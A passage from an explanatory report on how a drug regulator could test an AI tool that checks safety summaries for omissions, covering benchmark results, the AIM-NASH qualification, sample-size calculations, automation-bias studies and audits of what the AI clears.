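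The drop from 79 to 53 percent suggests that the models had trouble finding the right passage. Xiong and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as labels grew longer. A separate test of search software fits that explanation, since a standard keyword search missed about a fifth of the passages needed for one-section questions, even when it returned ten results. But the labels averaged only about 7,700 tokens (words or word fragments), which is short for a current model. Models of very different ability also scored almost the same, so the test itself may be holding down the scores. With the whole label, the smallest Llama model got 50 percent of one-section questions right, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, got 56 percent.

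Ambiguous questions are one likely cause. Suppose someone wrote a question about a drug's recommended dose after seeing only the label's passage on healthy adults. A model given only that passage has one dose to report, but a model given the whole label may add the lower dose for patients with kidney disease. The grader may then mark the better answer wrong because it doesn't match the short reference answer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that fuller answers can lose marks this way. They also note that labels repeat facts, so a model can cite a passage that supports its answer and still get no credit.

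The automatic grader, a language model, probably lowered the scores too. The researchers compared its grades with people's on a small sample. People accepted 12 of the 19 answers to one-section questions. The grader accepted only eight of those 12, and none that people had rejected. If it were equally strict everywhere, the 53 percent in the table would correspond to a true accuracy of about 80 percent. But the same correction would push the score for models given the right passages above 100 percent. Nineteen answers are too few to correct the results, but they are enough to show that 53 percent is not a reliable measure of the share of FDA questions that an AI gets right.

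Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones in the test, so the scores don't describe what a regulator could use today either. The test's design is still useful, because comparing the answers a system gives from the whole label with those it gives from the right passages shows whether it fails to find evidence or fails to understand it. An agency testing the hypothetical safety check should make the same comparison, but base its decision on results from the whole submission, because the AI will have to search all of it in use.

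### Other tests of regulatory judgment

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to judgment than FDARxBench, which tests reading. Ten models read 120 excerpts from fictional technical files and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each described system was to comply with a given article of the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training also rated each excerpt, and their median rating served as the reference standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. Its agreement score was 0.863, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters' agreement with each other was only 0.651.

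This doesn't show that Gemini was better than the lawyers. The two figures use different statistics, and a model can agree with the median of three ratings more closely than the raters agree with one another, because taking the median removes some individual quirks. One rater leaned strongly towards harsh ratings and another towards lenient ones. The direction of the models' errors may matter more to a regulator. One older model, o3 mini, gave a more favourable rating than the experts on 54 percent of the excerpts and a less favourable one on 2 percent. If a medicines regulator relied on an AI that leaned this way, the mistakes would mostly benefit applicants.

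A test on medical research found a split between clerical and scientific work similar to the one Baser describes. Bilgin, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors*, asked ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to check 17 rheumatology papers against STROBE, a standard list of what reports of observational studies should contain. Both models agreed perfectly with all the human reviewers on items such as whether the paper stated its objectives. On whether the paper explained how it had handled patients who dropped out, Gemini agreed with the most senior reviewer less often than chance would predict. The researchers suspect that the models took the wording literally, while an experienced reader could work out the answer from a table or flowchart. They did not report accuracy because they considered the checklist to have no absolute right answers.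 With only 17 papers, the results for any single item are rough.

An AI's accuracy can depend on the wording of its instructions as well as on the choice of model. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Performance in FDA Regulatory Science* tested three models on facts in the FDA's reviews of antibiotics for complicated urinary infections. Accuracy ranged from 37 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 67 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and invented information was the most common error. Accuracy was 59 percent with short, direct prompts and 44 percent with detailed prompts that referred to FDA guidance. These models are old now, but the result is a reason to test the exact prompt reviewers will use.

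Software built for regulatory work is not necessarily better than a general assistant. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (November 2026) reported results on 110 questions about the AI Act that none of the systems had seen. Only two of the five purpose-built assistants consistently beat ordinary models equipped with search. For each question, experts had listed a few points that the answer must contain, and the grader checked each point separately. In early trials, this method had matched the experts' own scoring better than comparing whole answers with a reference answer did. It would also remove some of the unfairness in FDARxBench, because answers would not lose marks for adding correct details.

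### The evidence that regulators accepted for AIM-NASH

In one case, regulators have decided what evidence they would accept from an AI. The AI is a company's tool for clinical trials rather than a regulator's own, but the evidence is public in unusual detail.

AIM-NASH, made by the American company PathAI, helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease. They score four features: fat, inflammation, ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells) and scarring. Experts often disagree about these scores, and a trial's result can depend on them. The developers trained the tool on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists on over 5,000 biopsies, according to Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025). In early 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued an opinion accepting the tool, which it called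 its first such opinion on a method based on AI.

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes how PathAI tested its model. PathAI first tried the model on biopsies it had kept out of training, using pass marks fixed in advance. It then locked the model so that nobody could improve it in response to later results. Next it tested the model alone on 607 biopsy samples, and finally it tested pathologists using the model on 1,501 cases, as they would in a trial.

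The reference standard came from a panel in which two expert pathologists scored each case and, if they disagreed, a third decided without knowing what the disagreement was. PathAI then measured how well individual pathologists agreed with the panel, and how well a pathologist using AIM-NASH did. PathAI had to show that agreement was no more than 0.1 lower on the agreement scale when a pathologist used the tool. The planned number of cases gave it a 90 percent chance of showing this if the tool performed as expected.

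| Feature | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with AIM-NASH | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Scarring | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

The tool passed on all four features and improved agreement on inflammation and ballooning, which pathologists find hardest to score consistently.

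The EMA asked PathAI for false positive and false negative rates, because an agreement score doesn't show whether a tool errs in one direction. It also asked what would happen if the missing scores had all gone against the tool. PathAI recalculated, and the main conclusion held. The agency pointed out that the test contained very few mild cases, with fewer than 1 percent of the biopsies showing no scarring. It also questioned whether beating individual pathologists was the most relevant result, since trials commonly use a panel, which AIM-NASH with one pathologist would replace. PathAI added a comparison with a second panel, in which the tool scored slightly lower but stayed within the margin.

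AIM-NASH also missed some of its targets. The company wanted to show that the tool gave the same score more than 85 percent of the time when different laboratories scanned the same slide. It showed this convincingly only for ballooning, although the tool was still far more consistent than pairs of pathologists. The coloured overlays that point pathologists to areas of ballooning had a success rate of 87 percent, but the margin of error extended below the required 85 percent. The EMA wrote that this study could not formally count as successful, but accepted the overlays anyway. It reasoned that pathologists would look at the slides themselves, that ballooning is notoriously hard to judge, and that one of the three evaluators accounted for most of the shortfall.

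A pass mark means less if the regulator can excuse a failure to reach it afterwards. Excusing the failure was reasonable in this case because a pathologist examines every slide, but it would be much harder to justify for an AI whose work nobody repeats.

In December 2025 the tool also became the first AI drug development tool that the FDA had qualified. The FDA relied on studies showing that pathologists who used the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did, and it left pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation (FDA, 2025). The EMA's acceptance covers only the locked version of the tool, used with one model of scanner and by a pathologist who accepts or rejects each score. A major change to the tool may require a new qualification.

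Most of PathAI's plan would transfer to the hypothetical safety check: testers would lock the AI's version, test it on unseen cases, fix the margin in advance, and compare the AI with whatever it would replace. The main difference is that testers can compare scores on every biopsy, while few safety summaries contain a serious omission.

### From old files to limited use

Testing should begin with files where a mistake can't affect the outcome. Old submissions suit this purpose, but the answers may be in the model's training data. MacGregor and colleagues note that the FDA must publish its reviews within 30 days of approving a new drug. A model asked to find an omission in an old file might therefore rely on the FDA's published finding that the drug harms the liver. It would then do worse on a new drug that nobody has written about.

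The agency should test the model on files received after the developer stopped collecting training data, or on applications that were never the subject of a public review, because the model may remember published reviews of other files. Telling it to use only the supplied documents doesn't solve this, since nobody can separate what it reads from what it remembers. The agency can also remove information from older files to create omissions that no published text mentions, though the model's general knowledge of the drug could still help it. The people who write the prompts should work with one set of files and never see the set used for the final test. Before that test, the agency should lock the model, the prompts and the search software, and write down how it will score answers, including answers that vary between repeated runs.

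An AI that passes can move on to a shadow trial, in which it works on live submissions but does not influence the decision. Live files are messier than test files. Companies send amendments halfway through, data arrive in unexpected formats, and the search may return an outdated version of a document. Reviewers do their usual check and record their findings before anyone opens the AI's report, and a panel then examines every difference between the findings and the report. The trial should include all eligible submissions during a set period, because staff who select the files may pick tidy ones.

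No agency could ethically defend keeping the AI's report sealed until after an approval if the report identified an unmentioned death that the reviewers had missed. The solution is to seal the report only until the reviewers have recorded their findings, and then have the panel examine it before the agency decides. If the panel tells the agency about a real omission, the AI will have influenced the decision, but only after the test has produced its result.

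A shadow trial can't measure the miss rate precisely because it includes too few omissions. If 5 percent of submissions contain an omission, a trial of 60 submissions would include about three. The trial is better at showing how many false alarms the AI raises and whether the system works at all under ordinary conditions. It doesn't show how reviewers behave when they see the AI's answer first.

In the last stage, limited use, the AI's check begins to replace a reviewer's. The agency might start with new doses of drugs already on sale, because it already knows their main harms, and leave drugs with new active ingredients until later. Reviewers would still repeat the check on a random sample of submissions. The agency should decide in advance which results would let it expand the AI's use and which would make it stop.

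### How many omissions a test needs

In the earlier example, the AI found 47 of 50 omissions and the reviewers found 45. Suppose both found the same 43. The AI's lead is then 4 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.5 points worse to 13.5 points better. If the agency had decided to accept an AI no more than 5 points worse than its reviewers, this AI would narrowly fail, even though it found more omissions than they did.

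To plan a larger test, suppose that reviewers catch 90 percent of omissions and that the agency sets the margin at 5 points, which is a policy choice. It wants no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing an AI that is 5 points worse, and a 90 percent chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the reviewers. These two requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 1.28 from the normal distribution. If the AI and the reviewers check separate groups of items, the number of real omissions needed in each group is

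(1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 757.

Only items with omissions count toward this number. If 5 percent of items have an omission, each group needs about 15,000 items, or about 30,000 across the two groups.

The answer depends heavily on how good the AI really is.

| Omissions the AI really catches | Omissions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 92% | 351 |
| 90% | 757 |
| 88% | 2,284 |

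An AI that catches 88 percent of the omissions is within the margin, but proving this takes a test with three times as many omissions as an AI that equals the reviewers would need. Such an AI will usually fail a small test, and the agency could easily mistake that failure for proof that the AI is unsafe.

The test shrinks if the AI and the reviewers check the same items. Each omission then provides a result for both, and only the omissions that one of them finds and the other misses help to tell them apart. When the two are equally good overall, the number needed is

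(1.96 + 1.28)² × (share of omissions that only one of them finds) ÷ 0.05².

If the two readers' misses are unrelated, each finds some omissions that the other misses, equal to 9 percent of the total. The share on which they disagree is then 18 percent, and the test needs 757 omissions in total instead of 757 in each group. In practice, some omissions are hard for everyone. Suppose both find 86 percent, each finds another 4 percent that the other misses, and both miss 6 percent. The share on which they disagree falls to 8 percent, and the test needs 337 omissions, or about 6,700 items. The overlap reduces the number of omissions the test needs, but it also makes the AI less useful as a second reader, because both miss 6 percent of the omissions instead of 1 percent.

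If each item is a whole submission, the FDA would need almost 150 years to collect even 6,700 items at the 2025 rate of 46 novel drugs a year. The agency could instead count smaller items, such as the harms to one organ in one submission. With 20 of these per submission, it would need 337 submissions, which is still more than seven years' worth of novel drugs.

Seeding makes the test practical. If the testers put four omissions into each file, 337 omissions would fit into 85 files. But results from the same file tend to be similar, since all four omissions can be hard to find in a badly organized dataset. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results in a file, the testers need 1.3 times as many omissions, or 439 in 110 files. If the check takes a reviewer two days per file, the reviewers' part of the test would take 220 working days, about a year's work for one person. That is a reasonable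 amount of work for a check that the agency intends to use on every application. Seeded omissions may not be as hard to find as real ones, which the agency can examine by comparing them with the few real ones that turn up in the shadow trial.

Some harms need a stricter test. Even if the agency accepts no missed deaths, a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. An AI that finds all 50 deaths in a test could still have a true miss rate of almost 6 percent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 percent, the agency would need a test with about 300 deaths, and the AI would have to find all of them.

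When the developer replaces the model, the agency can run the new version on the same 110 files and compare it with the reviewers' existing results, without asking the reviewers to repeat their work. This works only while the files stay secret. If staff adjust the prompts until the score improves, or the files end up in a model's training data, the test will measure familiarity with those files, and the agency will have to seed new ones.

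## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Testing the AI on seeded files shows how often it misses an omission, but not how often a reviewer who reads the AI's report will notice the mistake. The FDA's assurance that staff verify every output depends on reviewers noticing, so the agency has to test its reviewers as well.

The main reason to doubt that human reviewers will catch the AI's mistakes is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough checking. A reviewer may follow a wrong suggestion, or may not look for a problem because the machine reported none. For an AI that checks safety summaries for omissions, the bigger danger is that reviewers won't look for omissions the AI missed.

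### Why people stop checking

Time pressure makes automation bias worse. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained the bias by how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks most often when they already have a lot to think about. Regulatory reviewers are in that position when they handle several applications close to a deadline.

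Fluent writing may also make people less alert to errors, because a language model's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no study that had tested it directly.

People also check a machine's work less carefully when it has usually been right. The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Since every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions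 first, the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from them.

A drug reviewer would see a far better record than that. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, the AI clears 858, and only three of those contain an omission. A reviewer who rechecked every cleared file would find nothing wrong in 285 out of 286. At the FDA's 2025 rate of 46 novel drugs a year, the AI would miss an omission about once every seven years. Reviewers seem very unlikely to keep searching carefully for that long with so little to find.

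People defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to confirm, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer can quickly confirm an omission that the AI reports, but confirming that there are no omissions means repeating the whole search. Reviewers are therefore most tempted to trust the AI when it reports no omissions.

### Experiments with faulty AI advice

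Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a summer 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

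The doctors given faulty recommendations scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those given error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained an error, so if the whole loss came from those three, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on them. But both groups had an AI, so the trial doesn't show whether faulty advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it can be, since wrong recommendations pushed their accuracy below baseline.

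Doctors sometimes abandon a correct answer after seeing an AI's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then showed them a language model's answer with the passages it cited and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent overall. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the doctor was initially right and the AI was wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer. These doctors had at least formed their own answer first, whereas a reviewer who reads the AI's report before searching the data has not.

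Experts can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised crossover study in which 101 American doctors wrote management plans for real cases that had gone to specialists. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out valuable steps that the AI had suggested, and they scored below many AI systems working alone. The trade magazine Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which also found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. The magazine adds that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts.

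Results from live clinics are more reassuring about copying. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments wholesale. But this doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they caught. Doctors can also get information from the patient in the room, which a drug reviewer cannot do.

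### Finding skin reactions in patient records

In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to search long records for harm from a treatment, a task close to that of the hypothetical safety check. The treatment was immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer but can also cause rashes and other skin reactions. The reviewers had to decide from clinical notes which of 160 selected patients had reacted this way to the drugs.

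Two reviewers worked without AI. Two others received an assessment from a system built on GPT-4o, with the supporting excerpts, and could accept or change it. None of the four was a dermatologist, but a specialist had trained them all. The reference standard was a reading of the records by a specialist, possibly the same one who trained the reviewers.

| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with AI | AI alone (100 patients) |
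|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions missed | 21% | 9% | 18% |
| Patients without a reaction wrongly identified as having one | 13% | 8% | 12% |

The assisted pair also agreed with each other more often, on 92.6 percent of decisions compared with 76.5 percent without assistance. They said in a survey that the system saved time, but the paper describes the saving as about half in one place and as a third, from 15 minutes to 10, in another.

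This is good evidence that people working with an AI can outperform either alone, though each group had only two people. Lu and colleagues do not say that they assigned the reviewers at random, so the pair who used the AI may have been better reviewers to begin with. The figures for the AI alone come from a subset of patients.

Even so, the numbers allow a rough estimate of how many of the AI's misses the assisted reviewers caught. If the AI missed 18 percent of reactions and the reviewers using it missed 9 percent, they caught at least half of its misses, and more than half if they also rejected some of its correct findings. Reviewers working alone found 79 percent of all reactions. The gap between 50 and 79 percent could mean that the assisted reviewers searched less carefully, or that the AI's misses were harder to find than other reactions. The study can't separate these explanations.

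### What the experiments imply for drug reviewers

No published trial appears to have tested drug reviewers working with an AI that is sometimes wrong. The closest evidence about people who review technical documents comes from academic peer review. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submissions. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models and let others use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper. The choice of policy made almost no difference to which papers the conference accepted.

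In an anonymous survey afterwards, 83.7 percent of the reviewers who had used a language model said they had read and verified its output very or extremely carefully, but nobody observed them doing it. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5 percent admitted at least one use that the rules prohibited, such as asking the model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Reviewers who acknowledged improper or doubtful use often blamed their workload or unclear rules. Drug reviewers are professionals whose supervisors read their work, so they may well follow rules better than academic volunteers. But an agency can't assume that its reviewers use AI only to support their judgment just because its policy says so.

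Unaided experts also miss mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at another conference in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. That result is a reason both to measure how well reviewers perform and not to assume that an AI must be worse.

Studies of AI-assisted government review tend to measure only the software's performance. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluates an AI's checks of about 7,000 fields in 200 applications and rates 76 percent as needing no human intervention. It counts the AI's errors but not how many of them staff caught.

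Drug reviewers have advantages over the doctors in these trials. They have months instead of minutes, they can question the company, and colleagues in other disciplines may find what they overlook. Real consequences should also make them more careful than volunteers diagnosing invented patients. But errors were common in the trials, so a doctor who received three bad recommendations in an afternoon might become suspicious, while a reviewer may work for years without seeing one. Most of the trials also didn't test what happens when the AI reports nothing. The percentages therefore don't transfer to drug review, but reviewers probably also catch fewer errors than they would if they worked independently of the AI.

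### The miss rate of a reviewer and an AI together

Suppose the hypothetical AI misses 6 percent of omissions and a reviewer working alone misses 10 percent. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss a tenth of the omissions the AI missed, and together they would miss 0.6 percent. That is the best case for having a reviewer check the AI, and the figure is wrong if the AI's answer influences the reviewer or if both find the same omissions hard.

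The combined miss rate of the AI and the reviewer is the AI's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the reviewer also misses. The table applies this formula to 1,000 omissions, of which the AI misses 60.

| Share of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches | Caught by the reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (independent errors) | 54 | 6 (0.6%) |
| 50% (roughly the skin-reaction study) | 30 | 30 (3%) |
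| 30% | 18 | 42 (4.2%) |

At 30 percent, the pair misses seven times as many omissions as the independent calculation predicts. The pair still does better than the AI or the reviewer alone, but most of the benefit comes from the AI. The reviewer lowers the AI's miss rate by less than two percentage points.

That small benefit disappears if the reviewer also wrongly rejects about 2 percent of the AI's correct reports. The AI finds 940 of the 1,000 omissions. If the reviewer catches 18 of the omissions it missed but rejects 19 of its correct reports, the pair finds 939, one fewer than the AI alone. This could easily happen with the AI in the earlier example, because two-thirds of its reports were false alarms, and a reviewer who has just dismissed ten reports in a row may not read the next one properly.

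An agency also needs to know why reviewers catch so few of the AI's misses. Suppose reviewers who have never seen the AI's report find 50 percent of the omissions it missed, and those who have seen a report saying the summary is complete find 30 percent. The drop from 90 to 50 percent comes from omissions that are hard for both the AI and the reviewers, and the further drop to 30 percent comes from automation bias. Better working habits could recover the 20 points lost to automation bias, but catching the hard omissions would take a different search method or a reviewer with different expertise.

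### Green's case against human-oversight rules

Human review is becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector AI policy (Spatola, 2026, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*). Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has argued in detail against this approach.

Green (2021) argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that policies expect of them. Requiring oversight then does harm by making a flawed tool look acceptable. The agency can point to the person checking the tool instead of showing that the tool works. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who may have had no realistic chance of finding the error.

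He proposes requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The FDA's position fits his description uncomfortably well, since its tools stay out of the federal high-impact category partly because the agency says its staff check the outputs. The agency may have good tools and careful reviewers, but it relies on this assurance where it should provide evidence.

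One reply is that Green reads the research too pessimistically. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the evidence mixed and point to studies in which people did find automated errors. They argue that overseers can reduce risk if they meet four conditions: they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, can control their own attention and actions, and intend to do the job properly. FDA reviewers usually have the power and the intention. But they may not know enough if they see only the AI's report, and they may not stay attentive if its errors turn up years apart. The four conditions can help identify flaws in an oversight arrangement, but meeting them on paper doesn't prove that reviewers catch mistakes.

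Oversight can be worth having even when it is poor. A reviewer and an AI that together miss 4.2 percent of omissions do better than an AI that misses 6 percent alone, and a reviewer can also handle an odd case or explain a decision to the applicant. But these benefits don't answer Green's complaint. An agency needs to know the 4.2 percent figure to decide whether it is acceptable, and if it assumes 0.6 percent instead, it will delegate work that it would otherwise have kept.

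Green is right that the agency should have to prove its oversight works. His second stage is harder to apply to software that changes every few months, because a public vote or hearing on each version of Elsa would take longer than that version stayed in use. A regulator could instead consult the public once on each task it wants to delegate and on the miss rate it will accept, then test each version against that rate.

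### Ways to improve the checking

None of the usual remedies has strong evidence from experiments with faulty AI, and one of them can backfire.

The best direct test found no clear benefit from having reviewers record their own findings before they see the AI's, although this order should make their errors more independent of the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82 percent when they gave their own first, and 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their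 own first.

This result doesn't settle whether regulators should have reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion, because the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice. The AI scored 87 percent on its own, so reviewers who saw its opinion early were mostly getting good advice early. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the doctors judged first, and many still abandoned right answers when the AI's advice was bad, so judging first is not enough protection. It does, however, leave a record of the reviewer's original finding, so a supervisor can ask why it changed.

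The AI has to work independently too. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3 percent when the AI did. The doctor's diagnoses had apparently influenced the AI's. An agency should therefore run the AI without giving it the reviewer's findings, or their agreement will mean little. Used this way, the AI can catch human mistakes. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that models flagged relevant studies that human screeners had wrongly excluded. Having the reviewer judge first improves the review but saves little labour, because the reviewer still does the whole search. An agency that wants to delegate could therefore do this only for a sample of files or for the riskiest drugs.

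Links to source passages make an AI's answers easier to check and expose invented references, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, when the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) if they thought none of the cited passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8 percent) if they thought at least one did. When the AI was right and the doctor wrong, doctors were more than twice as likely to accept the correction if they thought a cited passage supported it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions might explain part of the difference. Still, the result agrees with a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased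 AI advice.

When Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, sent commercial models identical requests, the cited passages also usually changed more often than the verdicts. For the safety check, links to passages are of limited use because no passage can show that something is missing. A more useful display would list every serious event in the study data next to the place where the summary reports it, so that an omission appears as a blank.

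Protected time addresses pressure, which both the older research and the conference reviewers identify as a cause of missed mistakes. The evidence for it is indirect, because it shows that people check less under pressure but doesn't show that an extra day would help them catch more mistakes. An agency could test this by giving some reviewers more time than others with the same seeded files. Without a reserved block of hours, reviewers will probably spend the time the AI saves on the next application.

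Seeded errors are the most useful of these measures, because they show how many of the AI's misses reviewers catch. Testers give reviewers files with known omissions, along with AI reports that fail to mention them. They could reuse the files from the AI's test if the reviewers haven't seen them. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 such omissions, the true rate is probably between 22 and 40 percent, which rules out the 90 percent expected if reviewers' misses were independent of the AI's. Giving the same files to other reviewers without the AI's report would show how much of the shortfall comes from automation bias.

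If testers create omissions by deleting correct findings from the AI's reports, they test reviewers only on findings the AI was able to make, which may also be easier for people. Some of the test should therefore use findings the AI missed. Reviewers who know about the test may also search harder than usual, unless the agency plants errors often enough that searching this hard becomes normal. The testers must remove every planted error before it can affect a decision about a drug.

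### What the overrule rate leaves out

How often reviewers overrule the AI is easy to record, but the rate means little without knowing how often the AI was wrong. A high rate doesn't by itself prove that an agency's staff think for themselves, though the agency might present it that way. In the earlier example, the AI made 98 errors in 1,000 files (three misses and 95 false alarms) and 47 correct reports. Four reviewers could handle this same output very differently.

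| What the reviewer does | Files on which the AI is overruled | Omissions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 3 |
| Dismisses the false alarms but catches no misses | 9.5% | 3 |
| Corrects every error | 9.8% | 0 |
| Dismisses every report | 14.2% | 50 |

How often reviewers agree with the AI is a poor measure of whether they catch its mistakes. A reviewer who approves everything has the highest agreement rate, and one who catches every mistake has nearly the same rate because mistakes are so rare. A fall in the rate at which reviewers override the AI is just as ambiguous, since the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped looking.

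The same problem can make automation bias look negligible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer harmed 12 of the pathologists' 5,264 readings, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so the rate of harm when it was wrong was 10 percent. The rate would be higher still if the denominator included only the readings that the pathologists would have got right by themselves.

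An agency should keep separate counts of how often reviewers reject something the AI reported and how often they find something it missed, and then check whether the reviewers were right. These counts still leave out omissions that nobody found.

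## Finding errors once the AI is in use

Reviewers discover the hypothetical AI's false alarms when they investigate them, but its misses usually go undetected. If the agency adjusts the AI mainly in response to companies' complaints about needless questions, it will probably make the AI report fewer problems, and nobody will notice the extra misses.

The agency has to look for the AI's errors itself, because they emerge slowly from patients' experience. Suppose the safety summary omits a liver injury that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor with 20 patients on the drug will probably never see a case, and a doctor who does may blame alcohol or another medicine. Enough reports to raise suspicion may take years to accumulate, and by then few people would think to check the summary for an omission. A wrongful refusal leaves even less evidence, since nobody takes the drug and nobody can count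 the patients it would have helped.

### Auditing what the AI cleared

The agency can easily check the problems that the AI reports, because reviewers handle those reports anyway, but this measures only false alarms. To measure misses, the agency also has to search a random sample of what the AI cleared.

Suppose the AI checks 10,000 items, each covering the harms to one organ in one submission. It reports a problem in 400 of them, and reviewers confirm 300. Auditors then search 600 of the 9,600 cleared items and find six missed problems. That is 1 percent of the sample, so the cleared items probably contain about 96 problems. The AI has therefore caught 300 of roughly 396 problems, or about 76 percent.

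The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six missed problems. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 208 missed problems in total, so the AI may have caught anywhere from 59 to 90 percent. In the earlier example, the AI found 94 percent of the omissions in its test, which is above that range, so it is probably doing worse in use. An agency that audited only the AI's reports would have concluded that it was doing better, because 75 percent of them are now real, compared with 33 percent in the test.

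If searching a whole submission of 20 items takes two days, auditing 600 items takes about 60 working days. Searching four times as many items would narrow the range to roughly 68 to 83 percent if the auditors kept finding misses at the same rate. The supply of items limits the audit more than the auditors' time does. At the FDA's 2025 rate of 46 novel drugs a year, collecting 10,000 items would take almost 11 years, so the agency would have to include applications for new uses and doses of existing drugs.

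The estimate also assumes that auditors find every problem in the items they search. If they find only half, the estimated number of problems doubles to 12 in the sample and 192 among all the cleared items, and the AI's estimated catch rate falls to 61 percent. Judging by the skin-reaction study, half is realistic. Planting known errors in the sample would show how much the auditors miss. Software should pick the items, and auditors should not know which ones the AI cleared.

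### What a clean audit proves

Even if the auditors had found nothing in the 600 items, the AI could still have missed some problems. Let *p* be the share of cleared items that contain a missed problem. The chance that *n* random checks find no missed problems is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians usually treat 3/*n* as the highest plausible rate when the checks find none.

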